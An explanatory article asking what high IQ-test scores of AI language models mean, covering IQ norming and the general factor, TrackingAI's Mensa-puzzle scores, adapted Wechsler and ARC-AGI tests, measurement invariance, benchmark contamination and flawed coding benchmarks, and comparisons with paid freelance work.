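# Do AI systems with high IQ-test scores pose a threat?

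## What does an IQ test measure, and how do AI systems score?

An intelligence quotient (IQ) test is a set of puzzles and questions, usually timed, that psychologists use to compare one person's reasoning with other people's. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first widely used scale in France in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Schools, clinics, armies and employers later adopted tests based on it. In the last few years, researchers and hobbyists have also given IQ-style tests to AI systems, mainly large language models. These are programs trained on huge collections of text, and now often images, to answer requests in ordinary language. The strongest models score far above the average person.

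Some people read the scores as a warning that machines are overtaking human intelligence and may become hard to control. Others reply that the tests measure a narrow part of thought, or that a system's danger depends on what it can do, whatever its score. How much the scores matter to this disagreement depends first on how testers produce them.

### From puzzles to a number

An IQ score is a rank. *IQ testing*, a patient guide from Mount Sinai hospital, describes the exams as a way to determine general intelligence "in relation to other people of the same age". IQ points are not units of reasoning in the way that kilograms are units of mass.

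A test publisher builds the IQ scale by giving the questions to a norming sample, a group whose ages, schooling and backgrounds mirror the population. The publisher ranks the raw scores within each age group and fits the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A person whose result is z standard deviations above the average for their age has an IQ of 100 + 15z, where z is negative for below-average results.

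A score of 145 is 45 points, or three standard deviations, above the mean. On a bell curve, about 0.135% of people score that high or higher, or roughly 1 person in 740. Scores get rarer quickly in this range, with about 1 person in 44 reaching 130, 1 in 120 reaching 136, and 1 in 2,300 reaching 150.

Very high IQ scores are based on data from very few people. The publisher of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test that clinicians use most, set the norms for its fourth edition by testing 2,200 Americans. A sample of that size would be expected to include about three people above 145, spread over 13 age groups, so scores in that range depend largely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Norms also go out of date. Raw scores rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so publishers have to test new samples to keep the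 average at 100.

AI testers favor matrix puzzles, which need no vocabulary and little schooling. Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for high scorers, offers a free online *IQ Test* with 35 of these puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. In the practice example, every shape is black and each row repeats a single shape, so the answer is the black shape that matches the rest of its row. Harder matrix puzzles combine several rules. For example, shapes may rotate along the rows while their number changes down the columns. Each correct answer earns one point, with no deduction for wrong ones, so someone who guessed on every puzzle would score about six.

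Mensa Norway reports scores only between 85 and 145, and warns that the result is no substitute for a professional test. That 60-point range is spread over at most 35 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth around two points, often more. A gap of four or five points between two test-takers can result from a difference of only a couple of puzzles.

### The general factor

A matrix test samples one kind of reasoning. Psychologists treat it as informative about much more because of a regularity that the English psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even where the subjects had little obvious in common. The pattern has held up remarkably well. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests*, which describes an online assessment made up of many different tasks, reports that performance on nearly every task correlated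 positively with performance on nearly every other. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step.)

Spearman explained the correlations between tests with a single general factor, g, that contributes to every test. In the simplest form of the model, a person's score on test j is λ<sub>j</sub>g + s<sub>j</sub>, where λ<sub>j</sub> is the test's "loading" on the general factor and s<sub>j</sub> covers everything specific to that test, including luck. When scores are standardized, the model predicts that the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. If a matrix test has a loading of 0.8 and a memory test a loading of 0.6, they should correlate at 0.48. Statisticians estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. In a broad set of tests, the general factor typically accounts for about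 40 to 50% of the variation in scores between people.

The rest also has a structure. In a 1993 book, the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and identified three layers of ability. At the bottom are dozens of narrow skills, such as recalling a string of digits. These cluster into a handful of broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (working out new problems), acquired knowledge, visual processing, memory and speed. The general factor, g, sits at the top because people strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Matrix puzzles mainly draw on fluid reasoning, which is closely related to g in people, so a psychologist can learn a good deal about a person from 35 abstract patterns.

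The general factor describes how people differ from one another and does not identify any one mechanism in the brain. If people who did well on one kind of test did not tend to do well on others, there would be little or no general factor. This pattern among people does not show whether a matrix score supports the same inference about a language model.

### What a score predicts in people

According to Mount Sinai's guide, experts still dispute whether the tests measure actual intelligence or only certain abilities, and cultural bias can affect the results. It is easier to establish how well the tests predict outcomes, and they predict school performance best. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor in their test scores at age 11 and one in their national exam results at 16.

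Estimates of how well ability tests predict job performance have fallen. The standard figure used to be a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Employers tend to hire people who score well, so existing staff have a narrower range of scores than applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Reviewers made a large upward correction for this. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the correction was much too big. Most of the studies tested existing staff, many of whom had never had to pass such a test to be hired, so a correction taken from studies of applicants did not fit them. Sackett's team revised the estimate to 0.31, which ranked ability tests below structured interviews.

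In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected to the revision in 2023, arguing that leaving such studies uncorrected makes the estimate too low, since even existing staff have been through some selection. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues replaced the mostly decades-old studies behind the earlier figures with more than a hundred from this century and got a correlation of 0.22. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in job performance that is associated with test scores, which is about 26% at the old figure, 10% at 0.31 and 5% at 0.22. The dispute over the correction is technical and still open, but nobody in it thinks the correlation is zero. On the recent numbers, most of the difference between good and bad workers comes from other things, including practical judgement, which IQ tests barely measure.

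### TrackingAI and the Mensa puzzles

Most of the AI IQ scores in the news come from one website, TrackingAI, run by Maxim Lott. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its o1 model in September 2024, Lott gave it the Mensa Norway test, and it solved 25 of the 35 puzzles. Because the test is public, its puzzles and answers may well have been in the data the model learned from. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that Lott then wrote new questions and kept them offline. On these, o1 still led the other models by a wide margin. TrackingAI has reported both kinds of score ever since.

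AI systems can score much higher on the public test than on the offline one. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 averaged 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The older GPT-4o got 95 and 64, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 106 and 97. Contamination would produce gaps like these, but so would a mistake in converting right answers into IQ points. A harder test, properly normed, should give the same test-taker about the same IQ as an easier one, and CryptoSlate complained that TrackingAI had not explained how it does the conversion. The safest reading of o3's results is that 116 was more accurate than 136. About 1 person in 7 scores 116 or higher, and about 1 in 120 scores 136 or higher.

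The format of the questions also affects scores. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that TrackingAI describes each puzzle in words for text models and shows the original picture to models that can take images, and that it may repeat a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer. Whoever writes the description has already picked out the shapes, counted them and named their shading, which human test-takers must do themselves as part of the puzzle. The table gives the April 2026 scores on the public test for models that took it in both formats, as published in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*.

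| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus would rank in the top 3% of people or in the bottom 12%, depending on how it received the same 35 puzzles. The 73 in the last row probably reflects a fault in the test run, such as refusals or answers in the wrong form, because a system that can solve nearly every puzzle from a picture is unlikely to fail most of them when the contents are described in words.

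Some of the published scores also fall outside Mensa Norway's own scale, which runs from 85 to 145. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gave GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 147 in December 2025, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 in early April 2026. The table also includes scores of 73, 79 and 82. TrackingAI presumably extends the scale with its own formula. A model that scores 145 has solved all or nearly all of the puzzles, and the test has no harder ones to distinguish it from other top-scoring models. A few extra correct answers therefore don't justify comparing a model that scores 150 with famous physicists, as CryptoSlate did.

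The offline results are more useful, and they have risen quickly. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) put GPT-5.5 Pro at 130. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that by 16 July 2026 TrackingAI had two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, at 136 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 130. The GPT-5.6 versions that worked from images also scored 136, so seeing the puzzles no longer lowered these models' scores. The best offline score had risen 20 points in 15 months. Contamination is a poor explanation for the rise because the questions are unpublished, though practice on similar puzzles may have contributed. The human ranking given for each score is only as good as Lott's norming. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then.

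### An "IQ" without an IQ test

Another website, AI IQ, attracted attention in May 2026 with a chart of AI models on a human bell curve. It calculates IQs from the models' results on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare AI systems, rather than by giving the models an IQ test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), the site groups the benchmarks into four dimensions, scores each model on each dimension and averages the four scores. It limits how much a model can gain from easy benchmarks and lets it gain more from hard ones. A model needs results in at least two dimensions to get an IQ, and the site fills any gaps with deliberately low values so that developers can't improve a model's standing by leaving out a weak result. In mid-May, GPT-5.5 had the highest IQ on the site, at about 136.

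That is a sensible way to rank models, but it differs from norming because no sample of people fixes the scale. Somebody has to decide which benchmark result counts as 100 and which as 130. The site's documentation, quoted in *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, calls the scale "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence", and adds that benchmarks become stale. GPT-5.5's 136 on AI IQ and GPT-5.6's 136 on TrackingAI's offline test are very different measurements, even though the numbers match.

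### The Wechsler scale

Clinicians rarely rely on one type of puzzle. The Wechsler scale separately tests verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed, each with its own norms, and combines the results into a full IQ. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale's fourth edition for six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They turned the items into text or image prompts, and trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the official rules. The team had to drop tasks that require using a hand, such as arranging blocks or copying symbols, so it could not compute a processing-speed score.

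A clinician would not expect to see profiles like these in a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension, and several models reached the maximum of 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, and every other model fell below the 1st percentile, which corresponds to an IQ of about 65. An overall IQ computed from these scores would fall somewhere in the middle and would not reflect a model's ability in any of these areas.

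These scores don't reflect current AI systems, since all six models are long out of date. The Wechsler scale's working-memory tasks are also poorly suited to language models. They stop at eight or nine items because few people can hold more, but a language model can reread its whole prompt. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built a successor, the AIQ Benchmark (unrelated to the AI IQ site), with 428 new items in nine subtests. Some of its sequences run to 1,600 items. They scaled the results against the spread of scores among models, not human norms.

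They then gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. Compared with 1.5 Flash, the odds of a correct answer were about five times as high for 2.5 Flash, ten times for 2.5 Pro and more than fifty times for 3.1 Pro. Odds rise faster than accuracy, so a fiftyfold increase takes an item from 50% correct to about 98%. Progress was uneven across subtests. Two subtests required the same algebra, deducing the weights of shapes from a set of balanced scales, but one described the scales in words and the other showed a picture. The models came close to mastering the written version but improved much more slowly on the picture version. They improved least at spotting the missing part of a drawing or photograph. The researchers suspect that the way the models are built limits their visual progress, but concede that a shortage of visual training data could also explain it. TrackingAI's July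 scores were identical for words and images, which favours the training-data explanation, at least for matrix puzzles.

### Tests built for machines

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues kept the form of a human test and raised its ceiling. In 2019, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had proposed a test based on a different idea. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* traces its history. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so he thinks a good test should consist of problems that are new to the system and need almost no prior knowledge. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, closely resemble matrix puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

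The organisers chose puzzles that people find easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, out of between two and ten who tried it. This shows that ordinary people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task, but not how many an average person would solve alone.

ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Scores depend on efficiency as well as completion. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it.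 A system that needs many more actions than the baseline loses marks.

The leading models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 (9 July 2026), 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (24 July), 99.95% for GPT-6 (2 September) and 100% for GPT-6.2 (17 November). In July 2026, the family of models with the top offline IQ score, at a level that 1 person in 120 attains, scored only 7.78% on games that untrained people can finish.

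Part of the later jump comes from a change in the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and can condense a long history to make room for more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. The standard setup probably contributed to GPT-5.6's low score too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet in effect conceded this, but held that it is fair to use general settings open to every customer and unfair to use tools made for the test.

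Astra's score depended more on memory than on reasoning time. In the standard setup, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, varying with the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it stayed above 96% at every level, even with no reasoning. The setup accounts for only some of the rise, because even the 62.7% in the standard setup is eight times GPT-5.6's score from two months earlier.

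Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed Astra's record to heavy prompt optimisation and to an adapter that rival developers could not use. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, which weakens the second criticism. Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to hold AI systems back.

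Smaller models can do well on the static puzzles and still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55% on the games. The games are themselves simplified, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says that a perfect score does not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

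In 2025 Hector Zenil, a specialist in algorithmic information theory, and colleagues published *SuperARC*, a test on which language models did much worse. It uses a mathematical definition of randomness, in which the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones take one short line of code, while a truly random sequence has no description shorter than itself. The model is given a sequence and must continue it, or write a formula or program that generates it. Printing the sequence back earns little credit, because the model has found no pattern. Memorised answers are of little use, since the testers can produce endless new sequences.

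The language models of the time often just printed the sequence back, and newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. Zenil's team concluded that the models' progress came mostly from memorising more data. Their own program, which searches for short generating rules, beat all the language models on short strings of zeros and ones. The comparison somewhat favours the program because the team designed it around the same theory as the test. The marking also relies on approximations, since no procedure can compute the exact complexity of every sequence. The results predate the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and the claim about memorising is hard to reconcile with those models' success in games they had never seen.

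Later models are still unreliable on simple questions, however. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes it as a check on whether models answer consistently when testers repeat a question or alter it slightly. Top models still make mistakes on it. TrackingAI's figures don't show this kind of weakness because the site publishes an average of the last seven runs. A model that scores 130 every time gets the same figure as one that averages 130 but swings between 115 and 145.

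## Does the same score mean the same thing in a machine?

A score of 130 on a matrix test predicts certain things about a person. It predicts the same things about a language model only if the test works the same way for models as for people, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think it is a basic mistake to assume that a test score means the same thing in a machine as in a person. They want AI researchers to replace human tests with tests designed for machines. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

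### What makes two scores comparable

Norming turns right answers into a rank, but test designers first have to choose the questions. They start from a theory of the trait, write questions that ought to reflect it, and try them on a sample of the people the test is for. They then check whether the answers correlate as the theory predicts, drop the questions that don't fit, and try again. The remaining questions are good at separating people, but they may separate models poorly or by some other quality.

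The designers' usual model is a close relative of Spearman's equation for g:

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

In symbols, X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>, where X<sub>i</sub> is the score on question i and ξ is the test-taker's level of the trait. The intercept α<sub>i</sub> is the expected score when the trait is at the population average, which is set to zero by convention. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the noise ε<sub>i</sub> is everything else that affects the score. Designers estimate the intercepts and loadings from a particular population, and another population may have different ones.

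Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if test-takers with the same level of the trait it measures have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use William Meredith's 1993 definition, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of scores, y is a level of the trait and g is a group (not the general factor). An arithmetic test written in English breaks this condition if some test-takers read English poorly, because they will score lower than equally good reasoners who read it well.

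One weaker version of the condition, metric invariance, requires the loadings to match but lets the intercepts differ. A ten-point gap then reflects the same difference in the trait within either group, but a 130 may not reflect the same level of the trait in both.

### One score, three forecasts

Suppose that, in people, a matrix test has a loading of 0.8 on an underlying trait and a memory test has a loading of 0.6. Suppose also, generously, that language models have the same trait, with the same average and spread. A person and a model both score 130 on the matrix test, two standard deviations above the mean.

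For standardized scores, the best estimate of the trait is the score multiplied by the test's loading. For the person, that is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average, or 124 on the IQ scale. The person's expected memory score is then 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 standard deviations above average, or about 114.

Suppose the matrix test's loading among models is only 0.3, because most of the differences between their scores come from how many similar puzzles were in each model's training data. The estimate of the trait then falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations, and the expected memory score falls to 105, even if the memory test works exactly as it does in people.

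A different intercept also makes the forecast wrong. If the loading stays at 0.8 but practice adds 15 points to every model's matrix score, only one of the two standard deviations reflects the trait, so the estimate is 0.8 standard deviations.

| Test-taker (invented numbers) | Matrix score | Estimated trait | Expected memory score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 130 | 124 | 114 |
| Model, lower loading | 130 | 109 | 105 |
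| Model, higher intercept | 130 | 112 | 107 |

If we knew how much practice had raised a score, we could subtract that amount and keep using the test. A low loading is a worse problem because the score then contains little information about the trait, and no correction can recover what is missing.

Sühr and colleagues give an example of unequal loadings, though from a personality test. The statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times. The square of a loading is the share of variation in the answers that the trait accounts for, so open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

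The comparison is weaker than it looks because running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same questions on 100 days than asking 100 people. One person's answers may not vary from day to day in the same way that answers vary between people. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They could instead test many different models, but they would then have to decide what counts as a representative sample, when thousands of the models on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals.

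Still, they seem to be right about who bears the burden of proof. The 2024 models' lopsided Wechsler results are what one would expect if the test worked differently for people and models. But a score that isn't comparable with a person's could still be informative about models. To predict whether a high-scoring model will be good at other things, we need to know how scores on different tests correlate across models, which two groups of researchers have calculated.

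### A general factor in AI

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed models' test scores as psychologists analyse people's. For a later revision of the paper, they downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human test batteries. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 50% usual in people.

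The testing method explains part of the gap. Many of the AI tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer before tiring, and longer tests reduce noise and raise correlations. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The tests also covered a narrow range of content. None of the 12 involved spatial puzzles, the kind of task on which the Wechsler results were worst.

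Ilić and Gignac avoided the word "intelligence" and called their factor artificial general ability. They were cautious because the factor might reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skills already learned, more than the ability to work out something new. They wrote that this "remains to be determined", though later writers have sometimes cited them as concluding that the factor is achievement. Their data give that interpretation some support. They had expected to find four separate abilities beneath the general factor, including fluid reasoning, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

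*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) followed a smaller sample over time. It used published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks overlapped enough to compare, and all 28 pairwise correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82 and a range of 0.42 to 0.96.

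Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer summarised these scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much of the variation as possible. That average captured 90% of it, so most of the differences between the models' scores reflected how well they did overall.

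The share seems to have fallen since. Across four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% after that. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers moved from simply building larger models to training them for long chains of reasoning, writing code or using tools.

These figures come from eight, seven and four models respectively. Four models on four benchmarks are too few for any significance test, and Krakauer treats the last figure as descriptive only. He found no statistical support for a second factor in any group large enough to check. A more mundane explanation for some of the fall is that the best models were close to full marks on several benchmarks by late 2024. When every model scores between 88 and 92, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

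Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores. Most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as evidence that models trade one skill for another. But the subtraction alone would produce almost exactly that average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general component, so subtracting it leaves roughly the difference between each score and the model's own average. Those five differences must add up to zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), are better evidence of specialisation.

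### Why the scores rise together

A general factor among models need not have the same cause as g in people. If you gave a set of school tests to a group ranging from five-year-olds to adults, nearly everyone good at one test would be good at the rest, mostly because of age. IQ test publishers avoid this problem by ranking people within age groups. AI benchmarks have no such adjustment, though later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything.

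To test how much this matters, Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and checked whether each model did better or worse than expected for its release date. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks. With the trend removed, all ten correlations among the five core benchmarks were still positive, and one component still explained 77% of the variation. So the passage of time makes the factor look stronger than it is, but the factor exists without it.

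Removing the trend does not remove differences in money and scale. On any given date, some developers can afford far more computing power and data than others, and their models tend to be better at all kinds of tasks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they tend to develop the same strengths. Sühr and colleagues warn that validating a new "intelligence" benchmark by its correlation with older ones is circular, because all of them may reflect how much computing went into training.

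If computing power makes a model better at everything, a high score on one test suggests the model will do well on others, and a forecaster may not care what the common cause is called. The forecast fails when a developer raises the score without improving other abilities to match. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law would raise a model's average considerably, but few people would say that it had made the model more intelligent in general.

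Models' rankings on a benchmark are more stable than their scores. When researchers built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking barely did. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a good reason to keep using benchmarks to compare models. They add that rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that no comparison between a model and a person can meet.

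### Leaked answers and broken tests

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, apply it to AI benchmarks as part of a wider case against the possibility of AGI. A benchmark starts out as a sample of the ability people care about. Developers then choose training data, settings and which version to release with the score in mind, and the score gradually comes to reflect that effort.

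Contamination makes this worse, and it can happen unintentionally because models learn from text across the public internet. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which commercial models could fill in wrong options that had been hidden from multiple-choice questions. A model can reason its way to the right answer, but its ability to guess the examiner's wrong answers is hard to explain without exposure to the test. They also cite a 2026 review of 55 studies, which found no method of detecting contamination that works reliably in all settings, so outsiders can seldom rule it out.

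The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers used for about eighteen months as a standard measure of coding ability. Each task includes a real problem report from an open-source Python project and the project's code at the time. The model has to write a fix that passes every test, without seeing the tests. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's attempt to find out why.

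OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the problem report left open. In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those requested in the report.

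The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that were hard for o3, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If the other tasks were sound, a model using only the reports would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

Flaws of this kind make models look worse than they are. OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could recite some of the original fixes or details of the problem reports. Gemini produced one fix, with line numbers,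 from only the task's ID.

Landgrebe and Smith treat the audit as evidence that SWE-bench Verified overstated what models can do. The contamination supports that claim, but most of the flawed tasks marked correct work as wrong, which lowers scores, and the audit does not show which effect was larger. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a compromised benchmark can't show that an ability is absent.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had proposed less than five months earlier. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the leading models must have passed many of the broken ones. Some of those have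 tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. A model can presumably pass others by making a lucky guess or remembering the original code.

Matrix puzzles avoid some of these problems because each has one agreed answer, so nobody can fail for naming a function differently. But they are just as easy to leak and to practise for.

### Paid work as an outside check

Psychologists also check IQ tests against performance at school and work. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) similarly compared AI models' results on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with users' votes in LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, and with results on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. Models that did better on ARC-AGI often did no better in the votes or on the practical tasks.

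Votes are an unreliable standard, though, because people may prefer an answer for its style, and some developers have privately entered many versions of a model in the arena and published only the best result. Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the idea of intelligence and measure generality, which they define as a model's average performance over the whole range of tasks that matter. They write this as E<sub>t∼Q</sub>[f<sub>M</sub>(t)], where f<sub>M</sub>(t) is the performance of model M on task t, and Q sets each task's weight. Someone still has to choose Q, and there is no neutral way to do it.

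One reasonable choice is work that customers pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video animation, game design and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the input files and a human professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours. The team kept all but ten projects private to limit the chance that AI systems would train on them.

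Three human evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Nearly half of the AI submissions were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. About one in six submissions had corrupted or unusable files.

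OpenAI's o3 had averaged 116 on TrackingAI's offline test six months earlier. That score would have been a very poor guide to how well the agents of October 2025 could do office work, and this is the strongest evidence against reading AI scores as if they were human ones. But the benchmark is also very demanding by human standards. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours each through Upwork, and each submitted work in their own specialty. A clever person who had never used a 3D modelling program would also fail most of the projects. The index compares one AI system with many specialists, so a score of 2.5% doesn't mean the system is an unusually bad worker.

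The result did not last. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% on the index for that model. The table shows four recent models' scores on the index and on two of the other benchmarks Anthropic reports. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions, and OSWorld tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Humanity's Last Exam | OSWorld 2.1 |
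| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 74.2% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 67.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 57.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 65.6% | 83.5% |

The same model comes first in every column, which counts in favour of test scores. Over the longer run, scores on offline matrix puzzles and success at paid work have both risen a lot, as one would expect if a general factor links them. People who dismissed the rising scores in 2025 because the models could not do real jobs would have failed to foresee the later improvement at paid work.

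That is weak evidence for a correlation, because any two things that rise over the same year will appear to go together. A better test is whether the higher-scoring of two models released at about the same time also completes more of the work. Four models are too few to settle this, and their results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra scores lower than Fable 5.1 on both tests but completes slightly more projects. Astra and Fable 5.2 are both within a few points of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, yet Fable 5.2 completes twice as many projects. The October 2025 results don't settle it either, since the best and worst agents differed by about four projects, and the way testers set up an agent can make a similar difference. GPT-5's success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.7% when it worked through typed commands instead of operating a screen.

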